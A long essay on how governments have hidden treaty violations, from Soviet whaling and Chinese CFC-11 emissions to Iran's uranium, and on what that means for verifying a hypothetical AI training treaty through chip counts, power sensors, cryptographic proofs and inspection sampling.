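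Inspectors have still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. It last estimated Iran's most highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kg, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. That estimate dates from 13 June 2025, and the agency cannot establish where the uranium is now (EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). In the latest quarter, the only site it inspected in Iran was the undamaged Bushehr power plant (EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026).

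In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA replied that they were blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). In September Iran had called routine inspections under attack "materially impracticable" (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026).

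Iran's argument is self-serving but not absurd, because an inspector's report on which equipment survived could help an attacker choose the next targets, the danger described by Coe and Vaynman's model. But a government hiding uranium would make the same argument. The IAEA has suggested that Iran take "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). One such step might be to move the uranium to a neutral place where inspectors could weigh it without entering the tunnels. Iran would find it harder to justify refusing this on security grounds, though it could still fear an attack on the way.

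### Exceptions to the usual lessons

All five governments left something important out of at least one declaration, but they are a poor sample for judging how often autocracies do this, because they became famous only after someone had reason to suspect them. South Africa is a counterexample. In 1993, while most of its people still could not vote in national elections, its government revealed that it had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Like Iraq, it had done this without inspectors. But it had kept the operating records of its enrichment plant and let the IAEA visit almost anywhere, and the agency found no sign that South Africa had failed to declare any nuclear material. Iraq made the mistake of destroying its weapons alone, and it also lacked records that outsiders could check and a reputation that would make them want to believe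 those records.

Physical evidence exposed false declarations in North Korea, Syria and Iran. In Libya, outsiders learned about the undeclared chemical shells only because the ruler fell and his successors disclosed them. Iraq is the hardest case, because no sample can show that a country has nothing hidden elsewhere. Samples are most useful for disproving specific claims, such as North Korea's claim that it had separated plutonium only once. A government that wants outsiders to believe it should therefore make detailed claims that samples could disprove.

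Rulers have also noticed what happened to those who disarmed. In 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a way to make the country easier to invade, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West. In 2016 North Korean state media said that both Saddam and Gaddafi had fallen after giving up their nuclear programmes.

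But the same example can push rulers in opposite directions. Gaddafi completed his deal only months after the invasion of Iraq, which probably made defiance look more dangerous. Assad gave up his declared chemical weapons two years after Gaddafi's death, because American air strikes seemed likely within days. He secretly kept others, possibly to guard against Gaddafi's fate. Khamenei approved the 2015 deal despite his remarks about Libya, but the deal let Iran keep enriching uranium, so the country could rebuild its programme if the other side broke its word.

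Other rulers may find Iran's experience more discouraging than Libya's. NATO intervened in Libya because of an uprising, a little over seven years after Gaddafi agreed to disarm, and he might have survived without one. Israel attacked Iran while IAEA inspectors were still in the country, two days before Iranian and American officials were due to meet for talks. But by then Iran had been enriching uranium far beyond the deal's limits for years, so its experience does not show what would have happened to a government that complied.

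## Compliance with whaling, ozone and climate treaties

Chemists on a South Korean island detected a gas banned under the ozone treaty coming from Chinese factories. They did not need Beijing's permission, whereas weapons inspectors need a government to let them in. Members of the whaling convention had no similar way to check on each other, and the Soviet Union hid about a third of the whales it killed. Climate treaties depend mainly on governments' reports about themselves, which foreign experts may question but cannot audit.

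### How the Soviet Union hid its whales

The Soviet Union signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. The members, meeting as the International Whaling Commission (IWC), set catch limits and protected some species, and fleets had to report what they killed. From 1948 the Soviet Union sent in false figures. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, reconstructed the true ones from secret industry reports and interviews with former whalers. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them out of their reports. The worst gaps were in the Antarctic:

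| Antarctic catch, 1946–86 | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue whales | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

The fleets reported more fin whales than they caught, possibly to hide catches of other species. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* gives the same explanation for similar figures from that region, though Ivashchenko and Clapham are less sure of the reason.

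Soviet planners caused the cheating by setting production targets without regard to how many whales were left. Crews that met their target earned a bonus of 25% to 60% of their salary, and planners often used one year's catch as the next year's target. A fleet that caught 2,400 whales against a target of 2,000 might have to catch 2,400 the next year to keep its bonus. In 1966, 73.1% of the Dalniy Vostok fleet's catch broke the rules, and the fleet still missed its target.

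The officials in charge knew what the crews were doing. The Soviet government had its own inspectors on these ships, and they secretly reported the truth. In 1968 inspectors on the Dalniy Vostok received two telegrams at once. In one, a deputy fisheries minister objected to the killing of undersized whales. The other suggested that the fleet produce 12,000 tonnes more than planned. The inspectors threatened the captains with penalties, and the catch fell sharply. The ministry then told the inspectors to help the fleet meet its plan. Alexander Ishkov, the fisheries minister who drove the expansion of whaling, also represented the Soviet Union at the IWC for a time.

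Other countries had good reasons to be suspicious. Humpbacks became so scarce in the early 1960s that whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close. Soviet fleets returned two metal tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but said they had found them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. A Soviet captain told Sidney Holt, who was assessing whale numbers for the IWC, not to waste too much time on the Soviet data. But the IWC had no procedure for reporting another member's violations, and Norwegian officials feared that an open accusation would make the Soviet Union leave.

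The full story of the illegal catches came out only after the Cold War, when a Russian scientist described them to 1,500 colleagues. Berzin's *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* recounts the event.

### Observers on the whaling ships

Norway first proposed international observers on whaling ships in 1954, but none boarded until 1972. The Soviet delegation at one point said it would accept only observers from communist countries, and later insisted on renegotiating national catch shares first. Japan also delayed the scheme.

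Large-scale illegal catches stopped once the observers arrived. In the 1964–65 season, Soviet fleets in the Antarctic killed 1,018 blue whales, already a protected species. In the first year with observers they killed at least 17, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. Part of the drop was because far fewer whales were left to catch by then.

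The remaining cheating was fairly simple. When a catcher boat killed a whale that was off limits, it radioed the factory ship, whose crew distracted the observer for about half an hour while others cut up the whale. *What's the catch?* points out that each ship had only one observer, who could not stay on deck day and night. The choice of observers was also poor, because Soviet ships carried Japanese observers and Japanese ships carried Soviet ones while the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan. Some Japanese observers knew about illegal catches and went along with them.

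Japan was a democracy, and its whalers falsified their records too. Before 1972, whalers had to spare sperm whales shorter than 11.6 metres, and few females grow that long. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, compared Japan's reports from the Southern Hemisphere with the true records of one Soviet fleet. Only 2.8% of the females that the Soviet fleet killed were long enough, but Japan reported that 98.5% of the females it killed were. Japanese shore stations went on falsifying records into the 1980s. The Soviet Union hid far more whales, but Japan's voters and free press did not stop its whalers from misreporting catches that nobody else could measure.

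### Tracing CFC-11 to eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led to a worldwide ban on CFC-11 production that began in 2010, with narrow exceptions. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, so chemists expected emissions to decline slowly.

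Without new emissions, the amount of CFC-11 in the air would fall by about 2% a year. According to NOAA, the American agency that measures it at 12 remote sites, it fell by only 0.8% a year between 2002 and 2012, so emissions must have been replacing the other 1.2%. After 2012 the decline slowed to about half that rate, so emissions must have risen by about a third, to roughly 1.6% of the total a year.

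Stephen Montzka's team calculated the increase more carefully in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), and put it at 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25 ± 13%. Each range is one standard deviation either side of the estimate and should contain the true value about two times in three. Changes in upper-atmosphere circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown, which meant the new gas was coming from the north.

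Matthew Rigby and colleagues then used two stations much closer to the source, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* is their own account of the method, which works roughly like this:

1. Instruments measure the air many times a day. Clean ocean air gives a steady background reading, and air that has passed over a source gives a spike.
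2. A computer model uses weather data to work out where the air in each spike had been.
3. The researchers look for the pattern of emissions on the ground that would best reproduce all the readings.

The spikes had grown after 2012, and the models could reproduce them only if emissions from eastern China had risen. Rigby and colleagues (2019) estimated that the region emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Nobody located the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no monitoring station nearby.

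China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) estimates that the region emitted 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, less than before the increase began. Global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, according to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021). However, the new foam will keep leaking, and the same study estimates that the illegal production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's stock of unreleased CFC-11.

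### Whether Beijing knew

The central government had little to gain from illegal CFC-11. The gas was cheap and made good foam, which helped small manufacturers but not the national economy. Beijing had also received international money to end its use, and a scandal put its reputation at risk. In 2018 a foam maker told undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that local officials telephoned him before inspections so that he could shut the factory. This fits a pattern of local officials deceiving the central government, as they did with air-pollution readings before Beijing automated the monitors.

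But Beijing probably knew that some factories were breaking the ban. University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* reports that the authorities had already found and closed some illegal plants. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* notes that emissions of two chemicals involved in making CFC-11 also rose in eastern China, which suggests that factories were producing the gas there as well as using it. Production on that scale needs regular supplies of raw materials, which a determined regulator could have traced.

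The rapid fall after 2018 suggests that Beijing could have stopped the cheating earlier, but not that it knew the extent of it. Most likely, local firms and officials cheated while the central government made little effort to check. Inspection records from before 2018 could show whether ministers received warnings and ignored them.

### A waste gas from two dozen factories

It is harder to blame local officials alone for emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as waste when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* counts about two dozen such factories in China. Incinerators can destroy 99.9% of the gas at little cost. Under an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which China ratified in 2021, governments must ensure that factories destroy it "to the extent practicable".

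The newest full comparison is in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025). China reported 900 tonnes of emissions for 2023, but measurements at Gosan suggest that eastern China alone emitted 5,600 ± 700 tonnes. The 4,700-tonne difference has about the same warming effect as Austria's annual greenhouse gas emissions.

| HFC-23 in 2023 | Estimated from air samples (tonnes) | Reported (tonnes) |
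|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 900, for all of China |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | Under 10 |
| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | About 10, for all of Japan |
| North-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | 20, in 2022 |
| North Korea | 10 ± 10 | 8 |

Several democracies under-reported by at least as large a factor as China, while North Korea's figure matched the measurements. The North Korean match means little because the amounts are so small, and some reports cover fewer sources than others. Still, the table is hard to reconcile with a simple division between democracies that report honestly and autocracies that don't. China is exceptional in scale, producing 79% of the world's reported HFC-23 waste.

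Reports and measurements agreed well until 2014. Before then, foreign buyers of carbon credits paid factories, most of them Chinese, to destroy the gas, and outside auditors verified the work. The global gap opened in 2015, as governments began to report much more destruction without the same checks. Some factories may have released gas that they claimed to burn. There may also be an unidentified source, but an expert panel looked for one and found nothing large enough to explain the gap. The Environmental Investigation Agency complains that commercial confidentiality hides much of the data that would help explain it.

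China's missing emissions account for only about 40% of the global gap. Scientists can't yet locate most of the rest because they have no recent regional estimates for countries including India, Russia and the United States.

Beijing has known for years that foreign scientists dispute its HFC-23 figures. Estimated emissions from eastern China fell from about 8,000 tonnes in 2019 to 4,600 in 2021, then rose slowly. Publicity has therefore worked less well than it did with CFC-11, perhaps because a factory may legally produce HFC-23 as long as it destroys it, and an inspector can't tell from a single visit whether an incinerator runs every night. Beijing could install automatic meters at two dozen factories much more easily than at thousands of foam workshops. If it published the readings, outsiders could compare them with measurements of the air at Gosan.

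### Paying Russia to close its factories

Russia told the other members of the Montreal Protocol in advance that it would break the rules. It had inherited most of the Soviet Union's CFC industry and was supposed to stop production by January 1996. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) describes how Russia asked for up to five more years, arguing that the Soviet collapse was beyond its control. The other members refused to change the deadline. Over Russia's objections, they restricted its exports of the banned chemicals but recommended that funding agencies help it comply.

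Russia missed the deadline, using 13,955 tonnes (weighted by damage to ozone) of banned substances in 1996. In October 1998 ten donor countries pledged $19 million to close its CFC factories, on top of $10 million from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund (edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*). The other members warned that they might restrict trade further if Russia missed its new targets. It missed its 1999 and 2000 targets but stopped CFC production on 20 December 2000, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17*.

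The donors paid the companies only after confirming that the factories had closed, and the World Bank planned to monitor them for another five years (edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*). The aid therefore led to closures that outsiders could check, but it's less clear that it made them happen sooner. In 1995 an expert had predicted a delay of up to four years without aid. Russia received aid and still finished almost five years late. The expert's panel noted that doing nothing might speed up the process by bankrupting the companies that depended on CFCs. But that would have eliminated thousands of jobs, and a government under such pressure might have left the treaty or begun to hide its production.

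This is weak evidence about autocracies, because Russia in the 1990s had competitive elections and a weak state. The treaty's design may better explain Russia's openness, since Russia could get money by admitting that it couldn't comply, whereas Iraq had good reason to think that confessing would gain it nothing.

### Greenhouse gas reports from China and Saudi Arabia

In 2015 Chinese statisticians revised the country's coal use upwards for every year since 2000, by as much as 17%. The revision added about 600 million tonnes for 2012, and burning that much coal releases more carbon dioxide than Germany emits in a year.

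Guan and colleagues had already found in 2012 that China's provincial energy figures implied 1.4 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide in 2010 than the national figures. The correction came from a national economic census, which counted small companies that earlier surveys had missed. Officially reported coal use had also fallen in the late 1990s, partly because small mines that Beijing had ordered to close kept operating but stopped reporting their output.

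The revision is poor evidence that China's leaders were deceiving other countries, because the government published figures that made China look worse. However, Liu and colleagues found in 2015 that Chinese coal contains less carbon than standard methods assume, so some foreign estimates of the country's emissions had been too high.

China has been much less willing to let foreigners check its figures. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, the United States wanted international verification of China's emission cuts. China called this an intrusion on its sovereignty and accepted only "consultations and analysis". The 2015 Paris Agreement requires outside experts to review every country's reports in a "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive" way. The experts can ask why a government used a particular method or left out a source, but they have no right to inspect power stations. India and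 other developing democracies also wanted lenient review rules, so regime type does not explain the rules.

China's emissions reporting was poor but has improved. Rich countries have had to publish an emissions inventory every year, but China published inventories for only seven of the 25 years from 1994 to 2018. In January 2017, it submitted an update that had been due in December 2014. China's first report under the Paris rules, from December 2024, covers 2020 and 2021, and the next is due at the end of 2026.

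Saudi Arabia reported even less. Its first three national reports, submitted between 2005 and 2016, each gave an inventory for a single year (1990, 2000 and 2010). In 2021 it promised to cut annual emissions by 278 million tonnes by 2030, measured against a "dynamic baseline". This baseline is a forecast of what emissions would otherwise have been, and it can change with the country's oil exports. If the forecast is 900 million tonnes and actual emissions are 700 million, Saudi Arabia has missed its target by 78 million tonnes. But if it raises the forecast to 1,000 million, the same emissions meet the target. Outsiders therefore cannot show that the government has broken such a promise, even if every figure it reports is accurate.

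Democracies have avoided their climate commitments more openly. Canada's emissions were far above its Kyoto Protocol limit when it announced its withdrawal in 2011, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. American reporting has also become less complete, and Montzka and colleagues had to reuse the 2022 figure for American HFC-23 emissions because none was available for 2023.

### Evidence that governments could not withhold

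| Case | How outsiders learned of it | Did they need the state's cooperation? | Who was probably responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling | Secret records released after the Cold War | Yes, for the full totals | The fisheries ministry and state planners |
| Japanese sperm whales | Comparison with true Soviet lengths | No | Whaling companies, with the government's role unclear |
| CFC-11 | Air samples taken abroad | No | Firms and local officials, with weak central supervision |
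| HFC-23 | Air samples taken abroad | No | Factories, and a central government that has not closed the gap |
| Russian CFCs | Russia's own announcement | Yes | A central government short of money |
| Chinese coal | China's own census | Yes | Small firms and local officials |

Air sampling worked so well for CFC-11 because the gas has no natural source and lasts for about 50 years, and because chemists already had decades of measurements for comparison. The wind also carried it to stations in South Korea and Japan, where Chinese officials could not tamper with the instruments. Carbon dioxide is much harder to trace to a country, because forests, soils and oceans release and absorb huge amounts of it. Satellites can detect the plume from a large power station, but they cannot yet measure a whole country's emissions accurately enough to reveal modest deliberate underreporting.

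Some evidence of illegal catches was also outside the fleet's control. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that scientists testing the DNA of meat sold in shops have repeatedly found illegally caught species in Japan and South Korea. These tests did not exist in the 1960s, but the returned tags and the collapse of the humpbacks could have justified an investigation. The IWC's members needed a procedure that let one country accuse another based on such evidence, and enough confidence that the accused country would not leave.

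## What inspecting AI would ask of a closed state

Unlike the production of banned ozone-depleting chemicals, training a large AI model releases no gas that would reveal it to other countries. Foreign governments can see a data centre from above and estimate how much electricity it uses, but they usually need the host's consent to find out what its chips are computing. An AI treaty would therefore require a closed state to grant much more access than the ozone treaty does.

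### From a promise to claims that someone can check

The hypothetical Training Notice Treaty requires members to report any training run above a set size 30 days before it starts. Inspectors cannot check that promise as written. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that a treaty must specify whether its threshold is total operations or operations per second, and which types of chip it covers.

For a total, the sum is

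operations = chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips reach a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in just under 12 days, and 1,000 chips reach it in 116 days. To enforce a limit on total operations, inspectors have to add up work over months and across sites. They could enforce a limit on operations per second mostly by counting chips, but that limit would also cover large data centres used only to answer customers' questions.

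With a threshold on the total, a member would have to establish roughly five things:

1. It has declared every site with more than an agreed number of covered chips.
2. Each site holds the chips listed in its declaration.
3. The chips did the work that the operator declared and no other work.
4. No job, or group of connected jobs at several sites, passed the threshold without notice.
5. The notice came before the run started.

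The last claim matters because inspectors who discover a training run only after the model has been trained and copied provide information but no warning, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out.

Inspectors know how to count buildings and chips, but checking computations is harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues treat this as the central problem in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious work. Their judgment already assumes that developers can spread training across many small sites and that AI methods improve fast.

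### People, proofs and equipment

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Chinese and Western AI scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), by 12 researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere. The paper discusses three kinds of verification, which it regards as complementary. Broadly, oversight-based verification relies on people with access to sites and records, proof-based verification relies on cryptography, and infrastructure-based verification relies on equipment in or around the data centre.

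Oversight is the most familiar approach. Inspectors walk through the halls, compare serial numbers with the declaration and ask for the job log. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible now, though they take a lot of labour and leave the site unchecked in between. The most demanding audits, which would include taking sample chips apart, are not yet feasible. Video can replace some visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes remote video inspection as relatively established and invasive only while engineers set it up.

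*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the chip-hours, chip type, time and user of every job, along with the code and datasets for research jobs. Each company would then publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much of its computing went into making AI more capable, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor. But they also want companies to publish through a channel that punishes false reports, such as financial disclosures, and a company whose chairman is the crown prince would have little to fear from a financial regulator.

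A proof-based check starts with a commitment, a short code that a developer computes from its model and hands over. The code ties the developer to that exact model without revealing it. Each time the model answers a question, the developer produces a mathematical proof that the committed model gave the answer. Outsiders can check this proof without seeing the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such a system and suggests that these proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

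The Training Notice Treaty is about training, but a proof about an answer doesn't show whether the other chips in the building were training a model. Proofs of training still need research, and Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, considers it arguably harder to check that training stayed below a set number of operations than to check that chips only ran permitted models.

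This approach has supporters in both countries. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Lawfare, an American publication, describes a related technique in which one side runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only the result. The non-profit OpenMined has tested this kind of confidential computing with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute.

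Infrastructure-based checks monitor traffic on the data centre's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes equipment on the link to the outside world that records the time of all traffic and a fingerprint that nobody can use to recover the contents. If the verifier later asks, the operator must show that its declared jobs match those fingerprints.

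Inspectors may learn even more from power cables. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor around the cable feeding an AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program trained only on examples of permitted work then flagged at least 99.9% of the time segments that contained prohibited training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which prohibited training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds.

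The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so verifiers would have to respond only when many chips raised the alarm together. That seems reasonable, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. The program also has to learn from an honest recording of permitted work, which is a harder requirement to meet. Kimpson found that the program can miss training if the recording is corrupt, so the verifier's engineers would probably have to be in the room when the operator made it.

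| Approach | What the state must reveal | What can stay secret | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Sites, chip numbers, job logs | Model weights and most data, if the access rules are strict | Visits possible now, the toughest audits not yet |
| Proofs | A commitment to each model and proofs about its use | Weights and data | Advancing for answers, early for training |
| Infrastructure | Patterns of power use or traffic, and space for foreign equipment | The content of the work | Promising small tests |

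Baker (2025) warns in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these tools. A treaty signed tomorrow would have to rely on cruder methods. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. It is much easier to check that a data centre is shut down than that it is doing only permitted work, but better tools would let the data centres reopen.

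### Signs that outsiders can see

| Object | Signs that need no consent | What needs consent |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Silos, bases, test flights | The number of warheads on each missile |
| Whales | Shrinking populations, DNA from meat in shops | The catch on deck |
| CFC-11 | Gas in the air over neighbouring countries | Factory records |
| Biological weapons | Buildings, but little about their purpose | The contents of a fermenter |
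| AI training | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines, some chip purchases | What the chips are computing |

Daley places AI between missiles and biology. A large cluster of chips is a physical installation that needs power, cooling and a supply chain with few producers. But the same cluster may serve customers, civilian researchers, spies and the army, and those uses look the same from outside.

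How easily outsiders can detect a computing cluster also depends on where a treaty sets its threshold. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips draw 200 megawatts and need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. A thousand chips draw two megawatts and would fit in an ordinary office building. Chip purchases are a useful indicator in the Gulf, where the best chips come from American companies, but a weaker one in China.

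An open model is the nearest equivalent to an air sample in nuclear monitoring, because foreigners can test it without Beijing's consent. However, they can only learn what the model can do, not whether the developer gave notice before training it, and they can't test a model that stays inside the laboratory. A finished model is also easier to copy than a missile, so inspectors can't undo a breach by watching somebody destroy one copy.

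### Why equal inspections would not give equal knowledge

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the ways to verify what developers do. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* similarly proposes combining technical checks with intelligence, audits and whistleblowers. This combination would work better in California than in Shanghai. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies publicly asked the US government to prepare for slowing automated AI research, according to the American think tank IFP. A Chinese engineer who gave a data centre's logs to a foreigner could go to prison for espionage.

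A treaty could entitle staff to speak to inspectors in private, but they might not dare. In January 2003 the UN inspector Hans Blix reported that none of the 11 people his team had asked to interview in Baghdad would speak without Iraqi officials present. The Soviet scientist who revealed the size of Moscow's biological weapons programme had to defect before doing so.

The United States and China would therefore not be equally open to each other even if each could make ten inspections a year. China can learn about American data centres from newspapers, lawsuits, planning applications and company accounts. The United States gets much less of this information from China, so it would depend more on its inspections and would probably ask for more of them. China could fairly object that the treaty was unequal.

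Similar bargaining helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

The imbalance is limited because reporters seldom learn much about classified military computing in any country. So China would also have reasons to want inspectors in Virginia.

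### Inspecting 10 of 40 data centres

Imagine that a state declares 40 data centres and is breaking the rules at two of them. Inspectors choose ten at random. The chance that they miss both is

(30/40) × (29/39) = 0.56

so the chance that they visit at least one is about 44%. Visiting is not the same as noticing. If inspectors recognise a breach in 80% of the offending sites they enter, the chance of catching the state falls to 36%.

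A second round of ten visits makes inspectors much more likely to detect a violation, especially if they skip the sites they have already visited. But the operators of those first ten sites would then know that nobody was coming back, so it would be better to draw from all 40 sites again, even though this lowers the chance of detection by a few percentage points.

Remote monitoring can help more than a second round of inspections. Suppose all 40 sites have sensors, which have a 60% chance of flagging each offender and also wrongly flag four innocent sites. Inspectors visit the flagged sites first and choose the rest of their ten visits at random. The sensors miss both offenders 16% of the time, and even then the random visits may find one.

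| Plan | Chance of visiting at least one of the two offenders | Chance of visiting an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random visits | 44% | 0% |
| Ten more, drawn again from all 40 | 69% | 0% |
| Ten more, from the 30 not yet visited | 76% | 0% |
| Ten visits guided by sensors | 89% | 0% |
| Visits to all 40 | 100% | 0% |

The last column never changes, because inspectors can choose only from the listed sites. INF Treaty inspectors had this problem with missiles in East Germany. To find an undeclared 41st data centre, inspectors need satellites, power records, intelligence, a count of chips and the right to visit suspicious sites. If suppliers have delivered 500,000 chips and inspectors can account for only 460,000, the other 40,000 may be broken, resold or running in secret. As the case of Iraq showed, such a gap justifies questions but does not prove a breach.

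### Doubts about whether it can work

A count of chips works only if inspectors know how many there were at the start. China increasingly makes its own, so American sales records cover a shrinking share of its stock. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count chips as they left the Chinese ones, much as Americans once checked vehicles leaving the missile plant at Votkinsk. They would still have to take the opening count largely on trust. If an opening count of two million chips were 5% too low, the missing 100,000 could reach 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. Such a cluster would be hard to power unnoticed, and old chips gradually fail or fall behind, so an early error would matter less with time. China would also have to let foreigners into factories that American export controls are meant to hold back.

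Better chip accounting would not help with progress in AI methods, which I would be the more serious objection.

 

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run of 10²⁵ operations can produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ at the start. A state could therefore obey the treaty exactly and still surprise its rival with a more capable model. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities by spending more computation on each answer, without a new training run.

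The usual reply is to lower the threshold regularly, but each cut brings in more sites, many of them small and hard to detect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how states might check such limits. Research needs fewer chips than a large training run and leaves fewer traces, so a closed state would have to open its laboratories as well as its data centres. A more modest treaty, in which states promise only to give notice, can work despite some of these problems, because even a late or incomplete warning is useful.

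Fear of espionage could stop a treaty before negotiators discussed thresholds. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless. Each government would wonder whether the other's inspectors had come to spy. This is the danger in Coe and Vaynman's model, and Daley thinks AI makes it worse because better software can extract more secrets from the same compliance data. Even a series of bare totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

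Daley proposes checks that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side see what the inspectors collected and kept. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where software could examine sensitive records and release only the verdict. Nobody has yet demonstrated either idea against a hostile state. Moving military work to separate buildings would help sooner, though the treaty would then need rules for what happens in those buildings.

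State ownership poses a different problem, because the government that signs the treaty also employs the people who keep the logs. Power sensors and chip counts depend less on those employees' honesty. *Local detours on a narrow path* cites China's civil nuclear industry as a precedent, since the IAEA inspects there alongside Chinese regulators who work within party-led ministries. This suggests that state companies can accept foreign inspectors. But China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which facilities to offer for inspection, and an AI treaty on those terms would leave out the sites that mattered most.

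Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, thinks the verification problem makes AI fundamentally different from earlier technologies with civilian and military uses. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* more hopefully concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear negotiators managed. They disagree less than it seems, because the hopeful view depends on work that governments have barely begun.

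### A trial for two rivals

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite this Joint Verification Experiment as an example of rivals making progress on arms control through technical work. IFP recommends using the US-China AI dialogue to prepare verification measures, and the two governments could begin with something similar:

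1. Each government provides a small data centre with about 1,000 older chips and no military or commercial work.
2. Engineers from both countries install the same sensors and watch the operators record samples of permitted work.
3. The host runs a series of jobs. A sealed random draw decides which of them pass a miniature threshold without notice.
4. The visitors name the jobs that broke the rule and record how long it took them to notice.
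5. A second team of visitors uses the same data to guess facts that the host has planted, such as the size of a model or the date of its next test.
6. Both sides open the sealed list, publish the results and swap roles.

The number of staged breaches matters. If the visitors caught 20 out of 20, the method might still miss up to 14% of breaches, at the usual 95% confidence level. They would have to catch 59 out of 59 to bring that figure below 5%. The guessing team's score would matter just as much to a closed state, because it would measure a danger that negotiators can otherwise only argue about.

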